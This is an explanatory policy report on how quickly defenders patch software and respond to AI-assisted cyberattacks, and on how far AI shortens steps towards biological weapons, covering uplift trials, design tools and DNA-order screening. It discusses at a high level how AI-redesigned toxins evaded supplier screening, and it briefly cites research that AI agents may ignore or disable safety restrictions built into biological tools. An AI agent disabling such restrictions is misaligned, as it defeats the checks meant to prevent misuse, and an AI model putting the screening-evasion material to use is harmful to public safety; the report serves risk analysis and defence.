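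Spies often have no reason to hurry. Mandiant's median time to detect an intruder was 122 days in espionage cases, compared with 14 days overall, which was up from 11 in 2024. Some intruders who hid in network devices stayed for almost 400 days. Many organisations delete their security logs after 90 days, so by the time they notice such an intruder, they can no longer find out how the break-in happened.

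## How long defenders take to repair systems

How quickly defenders can respond depends largely on remediation time, the time an organisation takes to fix a known flaw in its own systems. Installing the patch is one of several steps, and AI speeds up some of them much more than others.

### The steps of a repair

Once a patch exists, an organisation that uses the software has up to seven things to do:

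| Step | What takes the time | What AI can do |
|---|---|---|
| Learn of the flaw | Picking out the warnings that matter | Sort and summarise warnings |
| Find the affected systems | Incomplete lists of what runs where | Search code and records, where they exist |
| Rank them | Working out which flaws attackers can reach | Check whether an attack would work in this network |
| Test the patch | Making sure it breaks nothing else | Write and run some of the tests |
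| Install it | Getting approval and shutting systems down | Little, unless it may act without approval |
| Confirm it | Checking every machine, including forgotten ones | Repeat scans automatically |
| Recover from any break-in | Tracing the intruder and rebuilding systems | Read large numbers of records |

Finding the affected systems can be hard. In 2021 attackers exploited a flaw in log4j, a component used in a huge range of programs. Dontje (2026) recalls in *There's only so much code* that defenders had to find out whether they used log4j at all before they could plan a repair.

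Testing and installation are slow for reasons that better software doesn't remove. A factory or hospital may allow shutdowns only during agreed maintenance windows, and a hospital can't restart a scanner while a patient is in it. Operators of custom-built industrial systems sometimes can't patch them and have to reduce the risk another way, such as by disconnecting them from the internet. A small organisation may have nobody responsible for any of the seven steps.

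### What the repair data show

The largest data set comes from Qualys, a company that sells tools for finding and fixing flaws. Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* analyses more than a billion records from over 10,000 organisations between 2022 and 2025. Each record is one flaw on one machine, and the study covers only flaws in CISA's catalogue, which attackers are known to have used. The table gives the share still unrepaired:

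| Days since CISA listed the flaw | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 61.5% | 70.7% | 60.0% | 68.1% |
| 28 | 44.6% | 34.8% | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| 91 | 32.4% | 19.4% | 14.6% | 20.6% |
| 182 | 25.8% | 11.7% | 9.2% | 13.4% |
| 364 | 18.0% | 7.3% | 5.1% | 9.0% |

Repairs improved until 2024 and then got worse. In 2025, more than one in eight flaws that organisations knew attackers were using were still open after six months. For comparison, criminals wait 4 to 7 months for an open-weight model about as capable as the best closed one.

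Qualys blames the growing volume of records, which rose by 78% in 2025 while the median time from detecting a flaw to closing it stayed at 9 days. In the same data, organisations also appear to have lost time before repairs began. The share still open a week after CISA listed a flaw rose by eight percentage points, but about five of those points were already present on the day of listing, because organisations had fixed a smaller share in advance. Counted from the day a scanner first detected the flaw, the share open after a week rose only from 58% to 60%. Earlier detection might therefore reverse some of the increase, and it is one of the easier steps to automate.

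The detection-based figure has stayed between 58% and 64% in all four years. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) reports that Verizon, the telecoms company behind a yearly study of data breaches, thinks this may be a "speed of light", or limit, for repairs that depend on human approval. A minority of organisations do much better by patching likely targets before CISA lists them. The limit therefore seems to come from how most organisations work, and could change if they let software install more patches without human approval.

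Verizon's latest study covers more than 13,000 organisations. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year* reports that they fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 to 43 days. That is much longer than Qualys's 9 days, probably mostly because the two define a fix differently. Qualys counts each machine separately, while a full fix in Verizon's study seems to require an organisation to fix every affected machine.

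The Qualys and Verizon studies aren't independent, because Qualys supplied data to Verizon. Qualys also sells the automation it recommends, and its customers include most of the hundred largest American companies, which probably patch faster than small organizations. The data end in 2025. As Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* notes, they predate the surge in AI-assisted flaw-finding, so AI can't explain why repairs got worse that year.

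### Averages leave out what nobody fixes

Suppose an organisation patches nine machines after 10 days and a tenth after 200. The mean repair time is (9 × 10 + 200) ÷ 10 = 29 days. If it never patches the tenth machine, that machine has no repair time to count, so the mean falls to 10 days even though the organisation is less safe.

In 2025, Qualys's mean time from detection to closure fell from 32 days to 23.6, while the share of flaws still open after a year rose from 5.1% to 9.0%, or about 47 million cases. The mean may have fallen partly because it counts only flaws that were closed. Most of those still open will probably never be fixed, because the open share fell by only 0.7 percentage points over the last 84 days of the year. Tenable deliberately excluded flaws that organisations never fixed from a study of how long flaws survive, because they would skew the results. That is reasonable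 for measuring how fast a team works, but attackers look for the machines that still have those flaws.

A survival table like the one above avoids the problem and gives a more accurate median because it keeps unrepaired machines in the count. Among flaws that organisations eventually closed in 2025, half were closed within 13 days of CISA's listing. When all flaws are counted, it took roughly 17 days to close half of them.

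Repair times also vary widely between kinds of equipment, which a single figure for a whole organisation doesn't show. Qualys looked more closely at 52 flaws for which it had full exploitation dates. For laptops and other end-user machines, the median repair usually took less than 14 days, because automatic updating works well on them. The median was 232 days for a flaw in the software that runs Cisco network equipment, and 125 days for one in WebLogic, a program that runs business applications.

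For 88% of the 52 flaws, attackers exploited the flaw before the average organisation had patched it. Half were zero-days, which attackers exploited before defenders could patch them. But attackers first used the WebLogic flaw 71 days after its disclosure, so a hospital that patched within two months would have been safe. The average organisation took 242 days to patch it. Qualys warns that these 52 flaws may be more prominent than most, so the 88% doesn't apply to flaws in general.

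### Does finding more flaws help?

Microsoft used to publish about 100 security advisories a month. According to Dontje, it published 975 in September 2026 and 1,415 in October, mostly because AI models were searching old code for flaws. Google's AI lab, DeepMind, runs a similar AI tool called Big Sleep with Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown flaws.

Finding more vulnerabilities doesn't help a defender who can't install the fixes. Suppose a hospital can test and install 100 patches a month. It keeps up when 80 arrive, but if AI raises the number to 150, the backlog grows by 50 a month and reaches 600 after a year, however quickly vendors write the patches. Finding more vulnerabilities could also do harm, because attackers can study each published patch to learn about the flaw it fixes.

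The arithmetic overstates the work of patching, because makers can put many fixes into a single update. Ten times as many flaws doesn't have to mean ten times as many installations. Most of the flaws are also harmless in practice. Dontje reports that attackers used only 3 of Microsoft's 975 September flaws. The number of catalogued flaws had risen by 105% in a year, but the number that attackers were known to use had risen by 37%. A hospital that could identify the few dangerous flaws would need to install very few patches urgently, so ranking flaws is one of the most valuable tasks AI could improve.

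The benefit of finding a flaw therefore depends on who controls the running software. A cloud company can find a flaw in its own service and repair it for every customer the same day. A browser maker can send an update to most users automatically. The benefit is smallest for open-source components built into other products, where volunteers write the patch and thousands of organisations have to install it. Most of the open-source flaws reported through Project Glasswing still had no known patch to install in November.

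### Black October

The strain became public during "Black October" in 2026. Besides the PHP flaws, Lambert mentions critical flaws in GitLab, which programmers use to store and share code. On 21 October, some European governments took websites offline rather than wait for a repair. This defence works within minutes, but it also makes the service unavailable.

The best evidence on actual break-ins is a Reuters survey of 16 security, technology and insurance firms, published in Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026). Most of the firms reported sharp increases in October, many between 30% and 100% compared with a year earlier or with the rest of 2026. The consultancy Kroll handled 72% more incidents than in October 2025, and Booz Allen Hamilton handled 27% more. Sygnia, an Israeli firm that helps hacking victims, turned away as many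 on 29 October as it had from January to June.

Those increases are hard to combine because the firms counted different things. The cloud security company Wiz saw three times as many requests for investigations, and GuidePoint Security received five times as many calls for help from regular customers. Counting requests can exaggerate a surge, because a victim that three overbooked firms turn away may be counted three times. Sophos and Huntress counted incidents and found no increase on the previous year, though Sophos billed 23% more hours. Rapid7 had 41% more incidents but no increase in severe ones.

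The survey is therefore good evidence that responders were overloaded, but weaker evidence of how much more damage attackers did. It also can't show how much of the rise AI caused, because other things changed over the year. But a shortage of responders is itself harmful, because a company that waits a week for help gives the intruder another week. The last step of the repair then takes longer at a time when more victims need it.

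Attackers seem to have capacity limits too. According to Sygnia's chief executive, one American company agreed to pay a ransom and the criminals replied that they were "too busy currently" and would return later.

Between The Hacks' *Black October and Cybersecurity's Urgency Problem* argues that the PHP flaws deserved serious attention, but that headlines presented nearly every critical flaw as an emergency for everyone. Staff who rush to patch a severe flaw on a machine no attacker can reach have less time to fix a milder one on a public website.

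### Shorter deadlines

Software makers and governments set their timing rules when finding and exploiting flaws took longer. Under Project Zero's version of the 90-day custom, a software maker has 90 days to patch a reported flaw. If it meets that deadline, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users can install the patch. Willis (2025), who leads the team, kept both periods but added an early announcement. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, Google now names the affected product and the date the deadline expires, without technical details. It also makes these announcements for flaws found by Big Sleep, its AI system for finding vulnerabilities.

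The early notice is for companies that build on other people's software. When the maker of a component fixes a flaw, every product that contains the component still needs an update, and users remain exposed until they install it. A phone maker that knows a fix is coming can reserve staff for it. The notice doesn't stop attackers from studying the patch during the 30-day period.

Governments have shortened their deadlines more sharply. On 10 June 2026, CISA (2026) issued new patching rules for US federal agencies, partly because AI may leave less time between a patch and an attack. Agencies previously had 15 days to fix flaws on internet-facing systems and about two weeks for anything in CISA's catalogue, according to Automox. They now have three days to fix a catalogued flaw on a publicly exposed system if attackers can automate the attack or use it to take full control, and 14 or 60 days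 for less dangerous flaws, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*.

The three-day deadline is ambitious, because organisations in the Qualys data leave about two-thirds of catalogued flaws open after a week. The new rules make it more realistic by letting agencies postpone fixing the many flaws that attackers are unlikely to use. In some cases agencies must also check whether someone broke in before the patch, which matters for zero-days. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for government use, is making matching rules mandatory by 7 December 2026. CISA only encourages hospitals and private companies to follow the rules, and any organisation that does will still need enough staff to meet the deadline.

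### The US clearinghouse

A third approach is to coordinate the handling of the many reports of flaws found with AI. On 14 July 2026 the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse meant to collect these reports, discard duplicates, check which flaws are real and help direct patches to the organisations that need them most. The Treasury houses it, and participation is voluntary. *White House Launches 'Gold Eagle' AI-Driven Cybersecurity Vulnerability Clearinghouse* (Charfoos, Reed and colleagues, 2026) traces Gold Eagle to an executive order of 2 June.

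A month later, outside experts interviewed by Cybersecurity Dive were divided on the clearinghouse. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, thought it could turn "AI noise into defensive signal" if the government ran it well, but doubted that the group handling the reports had enough analysts. Without more money, reports could wait weeks or months for review at the clearinghouse, adding to the delay. A central store of unpatched flaws would also be a tempting target for spies.

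Alex Stamos, security chief at the company Corridor, saw no need for the government project, since industry had already set up several similar ones. Dan Lorenc, who heads Chainguard, the firm behind one of them, expected most people who find flaws to keep reporting them directly to software makers. He also thought that companies had become much better at separating real flaws from false AI reports, so checking reports was no longer the main problem. He saw more value in the government telling people about flaws and how to respond to them. Operators of industrial systems that can't be patched would benefit too, because the government could advise them on other protections. Moussouris urged the government to record a baseline at the start, since nobody could otherwise tell whether repairs became faster.

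### Who gains in the long run?

Dontje argues that the surge in reported flaws will eventually subside. Old code contains a limited number of flaws, and software owners can scan their own code before an attacker sees it. When researchers discovered new types of flaw in the past, reports rose and then fell as people cleared the backlog. If programmers also use AI to check new code before releasing it, fewer flaws will reach users.

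A simple model shows what this argument needs. Let F be the number of exploitable flaws in running systems, r the share that defenders remove each month and b the number that new code adds. Then

F next month = (1 − r) × F + b

and F settles where removals equal additions, at b/r. With invented numbers, a system that starts with 1,000 flaws, loses 10% a month and gains 20 new ones settles at 200. After a year it still has about 426. If AI-written code doubles the number of new flaws, it settles at 400 instead.

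Even if the stock of old flaws is limited, defenders win only if they keep b low and r high, and r includes only flaws removed from machines in use. For hospital equipment that is never updated, r is zero, however many flaws the makers find. Unrepaired machines are the main reason to expect attackers to do well during the transition, because an attacker can exploit a newly found flaw immediately and needs only one such machine.

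Lambert takes a middle position. In October, Lambert argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview had been released as an open-weight model in April. By the end of the month, Lambert largely stood by this but was nervous about it. Lambert expected an expensive change in how the industry works and thought the number of new flaws would take a long time to level off.

Repeated scans of the same code could settle part of the dispute. If each stronger model finds fewer serious flaws, the old flaws are running out. The opposite has happened so far in Firefox, where Mythos Preview found far more flaws than the weaker Opus 4.6 had. The next few scans will be more informative because Mozilla has now repaired the flaws Mythos Preview found.

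It would also help to know whether attackers are using old flaws or flaws in newly written code, and whether the shares of machines still unpatched after a month and after a year are falling. The 2026 repair figures will be the first to cover the AI-driven surge. Counts of severe incidents would be better evidence of harm than counts of calls to responders, and Rapid7's flat October figure is slight evidence in the defenders' favour.

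## Which steps towards a biological weapon AI could shorten

AI can save an attacker the most time on the steps towards a biological weapon that depend on information. The other steps may take much longer, because they involve physical work with living material, which takes time to grow. In a cyberattack, every step happens on computers, so an AI model can carry out the whole attack by itself.

### Five stages and their limits

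Policy reports usually divide the work into planning, design, acquisition, production and delivery. The main obstacle differs between them:

| Stage | Main limit | What AI could save |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Knowledge | Weeks or months of study for a beginner, days for an expert |
| Design | Knowledge for a known agent, biology itself for a new one | Little for a known agent, possibly years for experts seeking a new one |
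| Acquisition | Materials and suppliers' checks | Some searching and paperwork, but nothing if suppliers refuse |
| Production | Hands-on skill, equipment and growing time | Days or weeks of learning and troubleshooting, but none of the growing time |
| Delivery | Hands-on skill, testing and biology | Probably little beyond background reading |

These savings are rough judgements, since most studies measure how well people do a task rather than how long they take.

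The slow stages matter most because shortening one partially can save more time than eliminating a short stage. In an invented example, a project takes 52 weeks, including 6 for planning and 30 for laboratory work. An AI that did all the planning instantly would save 6 weeks, while one that shortened the laboratory work by a quarter would save 7.5.

AI might enable a beginner who would otherwise give up to finish a project in two years. This benefit can't be measured in weeks saved, so trials usually report the share of people who succeed with and without AI.

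### Chatbots, design tools and agents

General chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude mainly supply knowledge. They explain a subject, help write a plan and suggest why an experiment failed. Biological design tools predict how a molecule will behave or propose new molecules. They are AI models trained on biological data, such as protein structures or genomes.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) summarises a meeting of more than 50 experts in June 2025. Several worried that chatbots would let more people attempt something dangerous. Others worried more about design tools, which could let already skilled people make something more harmful.

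These two risks used to be fairly separate because design tools are hard to use. The user has to pick the right tool, prepare the data, often write some code and interpret the output. AI agents can increasingly do this work, as the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) explains. A beginner with an agent could then use tools made for specialists, and a specialist could complete more rounds of design in the same time.

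The Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, cites a RAND study from June 2026 in which agents carried out the first steps of choosing and operating several biological tools. Another RAND study, from July, suggests that restrictions built into individual tools will not be enough, because agents may ignore or disable them. The Forum does not estimate how much time an agent saves, and most of its concerns are about what agents may be able to do later.

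### Written plans and test questions

In the first large trials, participants made plans on paper. In January 2024 OpenAI gave planning tasks to 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Half of each group could use GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half only the internet. With GPT-4, accuracy on a ten-point scale was 0.88 points higher for the biologists and 0.25 points higher for the students, but neither difference was statistically significant. RAND ran a similar exercise with teams playing attackers, and found no significant difference between plans made with and without a chatbot.

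Later models helped more. Anthropic found that biologists with doctorates did about twice as well on a written virology task with Claude Opus 4.5 as with the internet alone. In a 2026 trial reported with Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 without it, though graders considered none of the plans fully workable. The tests differed, so the scores don't form a trend, and the companies were testing their own products.

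Troubleshooting is closer to laboratory work than planning is. Questions in the Virology Capabilities Test cover what went wrong in an experiment and what to do next. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of expert virologists on questions from their own specialties (METR, 2026). The experts could look things up but could not consult colleagues. This was a strong result, but the test measured advice, not whether anyone could carry it out.

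The fourfold gain in accuracy mentioned earlier (4.16, 95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87) comes from *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 57 novices worked on eight sets of written and computer tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI also outscored experts without it on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them.

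*Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that many biology tests are now saturated, like the cyber tests described earlier. Recent gains were concentrated in the difficult tasks that researchers think matter most for real risk.

In November, Anthropic reported on expert teams who used Claude Mythos 5.2 in two scenarios, one involving viruses that infect bacteria (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). Graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model. The corresponding estimate for work done with the September model, Opus 5.5, was 8.4 days. Most participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2.

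If the work really took 16 hours, or two working days, the model saved about 13 days. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model cited irrelevant literature and overrated the novelty of small changes. An attacker who gets an unworkable plan about 13 days sooner gains little, and may lose months in the laboratory finding out what is wrong with it.

### The laboratory trial of novices

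The best evidence on hands-on work is a randomised trial that the research group Active Site ran in the summer of 2025 with 153 people who had almost no laboratory experience (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Half had only the internet, and the other half also had the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

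Participants attempted five tasks modelled on rebuilding a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. The study mainly measured how many completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

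AI made no detectable difference to the main result. It seems to have helped participants grow cells, which the AI group did about six days sooner and in fewer attempts. This is one of the few measured time savings in this field, but participants worked only four hours a day and on several tasks at once, so we can't directly infer how much time AI would save someone working full-time.

The AI group also generally got further. Hong and colleagues divided the later tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Pooling all the tasks, they estimate that AI raises success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have reduced success somewhat or more than doubled it, but a fourfold gain like the one on written tasks is very unlikely.

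The trial was too small to answer its main question. Its designers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. With the success rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result therefore rules out a huge effect of mid-2025 chatbots on beginners, but not a moderate one.

The conditions also differed from those a real attacker would face. Participants' work was easier because they had a laboratory and supplies ready for them and never had to join the tasks into one project. But they had only eight weeks and could not work on the tasks at home, which made it harder. The Frontier Model Forum, one of the trial's two funders, was consulted on the design but had no authority over it.

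### Why good plans can fail in the laboratory

A written plan can score well despite a wrong detail that could make the experiment fail. Beginners are also poorly equipped to catch such errors, and may spend a week following a doubtful answer that a trained biologist could question.

Some skills are easier to show than to describe. Participants in both groups of the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work, although the models could process images. Between the second and eighth weeks, confidence in the models fell among participants who used them and rose among those who had no access.

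In November, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) challenged many readers' conclusion that the trial proved hands-on skill was the main barrier. It came after SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and RAND had gone through the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. The paper looked at the DNA task, which begins with choosing which of the supplied pieces of DNA to use, a choice that needs no manual skill.

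According to the notebooks, only 29 people in the AI group had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) made the right product. 27 people used a wrong combination of pieces in their last attempt, and four more chose an unsuitable method. The original data suggested that most people failed at the bench, because the success rate was only 21% among the 56 people who had requested the right pieces. But many of those people had also requested wrong ones.

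So bad advice caused some of the failures that had looked like clumsiness. The 41% may be too optimistic for the other participants, since those who chose correctly may have been more able to begin with. Rodriguez and colleagues also report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and they expect a new trial to find a larger effect.

EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) reports that AISI found models getting better at biology questions but still struggling to design plasmids (small rings of DNA used in laboratories) from start to finish. Choosing from a supplied set is easier than designing a whole plasmid, so the two findings are compatible. Nobody will know how much the newer models' better advice helps until someone repeats the trial.

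### Is hands-on skill a lasting barrier?

Sceptics of the biological threat heavily emphasise the importance of tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain by practice and find hard to write down. There is good historical evidence for their argument. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists in the early 1990s, but its biological attacks are not known to have killed anyone. The Soviet programme had state funding and tens of thousands of staff, and still struggled to move production from one site to another. In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, the political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley attributes such difficulties to the need for tacit knowledge and to poor organisation, which secrecy made worse.

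In October 2026 a group of SecureBio scientists replied that the term covers skills of very different difficulty. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, estimate how long each kind takes to learn:

| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
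| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

Jia and colleagues argue that the simplest kinds of misuse need only the skills near the top of the table. They cite the 7,500 students who enter an international genetic engineering competition each year as evidence that ordinary people can learn these skills. However, most of those students have teachers, which a lone attacker would lack. The times in the table are the scientists' own estimates, based on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience.

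In the novice trial, more than half of the internet-only group taught themselves to grow cells, a task that many people had expected to need a mentor. But fewer than one in fourteen managed all three core tasks. The trial lasted eight weeks, which is at the short end of most of the ranges in the table. It doesn't show how many would have succeeded in a year, and an attacker willing to spend that long can make many more attempts.

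The disagreement is partly about which missing skill stops an attacker. If attackers struggle to follow a known procedure, AI coaching might save them some weeks, and they would learn the rest through practice. If they struggle to diagnose unfamiliar failures, a skill that takes years of experience, AI would have to replace an expert's judgement. The virologist test suggests that models contain a lot of troubleshooting knowledge, but the trial suggests that beginners in 2025 could not extract enough of it.

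AI may be more useful to people who already work in a laboratory. OpenAI and the biosecurity start-up Red Queen Bio had GPT-5 improve a standard laboratory procedure over several rounds of real experiments, and the model came up with a new mechanism. A beginner could not have given it reliable results to learn from. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases, published by Anthropic in September, in which scientists used Claude for research that could also serve harmful ends. Five cases can't show how common such research is, and the possibility of harmful use doesn't prove harmful intent. But all five involved trained people, whom the novice trial did not study.

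METR, one of whose researchers helped lead the trial, wants similar experiments with teams of experts. These will be harder to run because experts are harder to recruit and it is less clear what counts as success when the goal is something new.

An attacker without the necessary skills could also save training time by paying someone else to do the work. Contract laboratories sell skilled labour, and "cloud laboratories" let customers send instructions over the internet to automated equipment. The Frontier Model Forum warns that AI agents connected to such services could lower the barrier further. However, a company that receives an order can ask questions about it, which gives defenders another chance to notice the attack if the company checks its customers.

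None of this addresses the organisational failures in Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's history. An AI agent might keep a small group's work organised, which the Forum lists as a risk, but it can't remove the need for secrecy or make biological material behave the same way in every laboratory.

### What design tools can and can't do

Design tools could help a different kind of attacker, an expert or a state that wants a biological agent more harmful than those found in nature. In March 2025, the US National Academies concluded in *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* that these tools could design fairly simple structures, such as individual proteins, but not a new virus. The data needed to train a tool to design one did not exist, and someone would still have to build and test any design it produced.

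Newer work has made that assessment partly out of date. In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported using AI to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They tested about 300 designs, and 16 worked. Evo 2, a related model published in *Nature* in March 2026, can predict the effects of genetic changes and help with design at the scale of whole genomes.

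The Arc and Stanford viruses can't infect people. They have very small genomes, and the researchers started from one of the best-studied viruses in biology. The experiment shows that AI can design a working virus in an easy case, but designing a human disease with chosen properties would be much harder. About 95% of the designs failed. A group with good laboratories can sort through 300 candidates quickly, but for anyone else each failure adds delay, so the tool moves the delay from design to testing.

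The *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools* (2025), by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe, assessed 57 leading tools and placed 13 in its highest category of misuse risk. Eight of the 13 were fully open source, so people can already get them without delay. A high rating means that a tool's abilities could be misused, not that anyone has made a weapon with it.

Developers sometimes leave data on dangerous viruses out of a tool's training. The Frontier Model Forum warns that later training may partly restore the missing ability, and that coding agents may help people with that training. Agents could therefore let less specialised users do work that used to require an expert.

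Developers judge that their general models cannot yet replace the experts who would do this work. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treats the model as able to help with known weapons but not novel ones, because recurring failures limit how far it can replace scarce specialists. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 has probably not crossed the threshold for novel weapons either, but doubts that Anthropic's method would reveal the crossing in advance.

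### Biology skills in open-weight models

Access to the model is the barrier that developers still control for known agents. Anthropic says its public model Fable 5, released in June 2026, can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give a malicious user significant uplift, so it blocks many biology requests. Such filters performed poorly in 2025, when about 90% of participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues said they had little trouble getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. Developers have since strengthened these safeguards.

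Users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards altogether, so its underlying ability matters more. Zhang reports that OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b before releasing it in August 2025. On questions about tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model. Open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well, and the best open and closed models came within five points of the estimated score for human experts.

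By that measure, open-weight models hardly lagged behind closed ones in biology in 2025. But this was only one test, and models with similar scores on questions can perform differently in long, practical work, as the cyber ranges showed. The novice trial also found that closed models from about the same date, with no filters, helped beginners little in the laboratory, so downloading a similar open-weight model would not have made those beginners much more dangerous.

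The closed models of 2026 are much better, and open ones will follow. If open models trail closed ones by about four months in biology, as they do in general, anyone could download a model as capable as Fable 5 from about October 2026. If the lag is instead the 4 to 7 months that AISI found for cyber skills, the date falls between October 2026 and January 2027. A developer could try to delay this by removing biology data, as Moonshot did with hacking data.

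Laboratory evidence arrives slowly. A team of four took more than a year to set up and run the novice trial, which cost $1.9 million. Four new frontier models came out during the trial, and the results appeared six months after it ended. METR proposes running such trials about twice a year, and accepts that a developer might release a closed model first and tighten its safeguards if a trial then finds a danger. If the model is open-weight and the result comes six months after release, the developer can no longer restrict who has it.

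## How long it takes to detect and counter a biological attack

Defenders' first chance to stop a biological attack may come before anyone is ill, when the attacker orders DNA from a manufacturer. If they miss that chance, they have to notice the outbreak, identify the agent, and design, test, manufacture and distribute a vaccine or drug. COVID-19 provides the best measured times for most of these steps. Some took only days, but the trials took about eight months and distribution took longer.

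### Checking DNA orders

In synthesis screening, companies that make DNA check their orders and customers. Software compares each order with databases of known toxins and pathogens and flags close matches for review, as *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* explains. The companies also check who the customer is and whether the stated research purpose is plausible.

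The screening software detects dangerous sequences by their similarity to known ones. In October 2023 Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft found that freely available AI design tools could weaken this check by rewriting a toxin so that it looked unfamiliar but might still work. Thousands of redesigned versions of the poison ricin passed the screening software of two large suppliers. A wider team then tested about 76,000 designs based on 72 harmful proteins, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*. Of the 72 proteins, 62 were toxins and 10 came from viruses. The results appeared in *Science* as *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025).

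*‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* (Ticong, 2025) reports that one screening tool flagged only about 23% of the toxin designs before the software was updated. Updates raised the average detection rate to 72%. Other accounts say the updated tools missed only about 3%. The figures probably differ because the 72% covers all the designs, while the 3% covers only those that computer predictions rated most likely to work. The researchers did not make any of the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been toxic.

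The repair is one of the few biosecurity responses that have been timed. Wittmann says in a Microsoft Research podcast that all the major screening platforms had a first fix, for ricin, within one or two weeks. Extending it to other proteins and distributing it to suppliers worldwide took 10 months, according to Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat*. Publication took two years, mostly because the team had to decide which details were safe to release.

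Ten months is probably a favourable result, because defenders found the weakness first and only had to update software. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* describes how they also copied the emergency procedures that computer-security teams use for newly found flaws.

The updated screening tools have remained effective so far. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test of four of them. Two did well without further changes, and newer versions of the other two performed better. Separate laboratory work with harmless proteins suggests that it is hard to use current design tools to make proteins that both function and escape detection by the updated software. Wittmann and colleagues expect this protection to weaken as design tools improve. Software that screens sequences by their function, instead of their similarity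 to known sequences, is not yet ready for use. James Diggans of the DNA supplier Twist Bioscience wants the original study repeated every six months, because the design tools it used were already two years old at publication.

Better software helps only if suppliers use it and act on its warnings. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* describes a test in which researchers posed as an organisation with no laboratory and placed an order that suppliers should have stopped. Of 38 suppliers, 36 filled it, including 12 of the 13 members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, the industry's biosecurity group. The order involved a known virus that had not been redesigned with AI, so this gap is more basic than the one Microsoft found.

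The rules are also patchy. *Biodefense Blind Spot* (Nabi, 2026) reports that the consortium's members have about 80% of the world's capacity, but that nobody verifies their screening. In the United States, researchers with federal funding must buy from suppliers that screen, but private customers can buy from suppliers that don't. In October 2025 Diggans said the government was rewriting the 2024 framework that sets this requirement. *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* notes that Britain, the EU and New Zealand have also put forward guidance or legislation.

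Diggans says that "close to zero" people have tried to order malicious proteins, so suppliers have hardly any experience of stopping a real attacker.

### What 15 days are worth

Once a contagious agent is spreading, an initial N₀ cases grow by the same doubling formula as the cyber time horizons:

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/d)

If cases double every 5 days and nothing else changes, each original case becomes about 1.05 million (2²⁰) after 100 days, or 20 doublings. Detecting the outbreak 15 days earlier removes three doublings, so the response starts with one-eighth as many cases.

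Real outbreaks can't grow like this for long. With 10,000 initial cases, the formula gives more than 10 billion after 100 days, which exceeds the world's population. Growth slows as people become immune, avoid each other or follow official restrictions. An outbreak with only a few cases may also die out by chance. The eightfold advantage disappears if officials spend the extra 15 days waiting for more evidence.

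An attacker can also infect more people at the start. If cases double every five days, a release that infects eight times as many people puts the outbreak three doublings ahead, which cancels the benefit of detecting it 15 days sooner.

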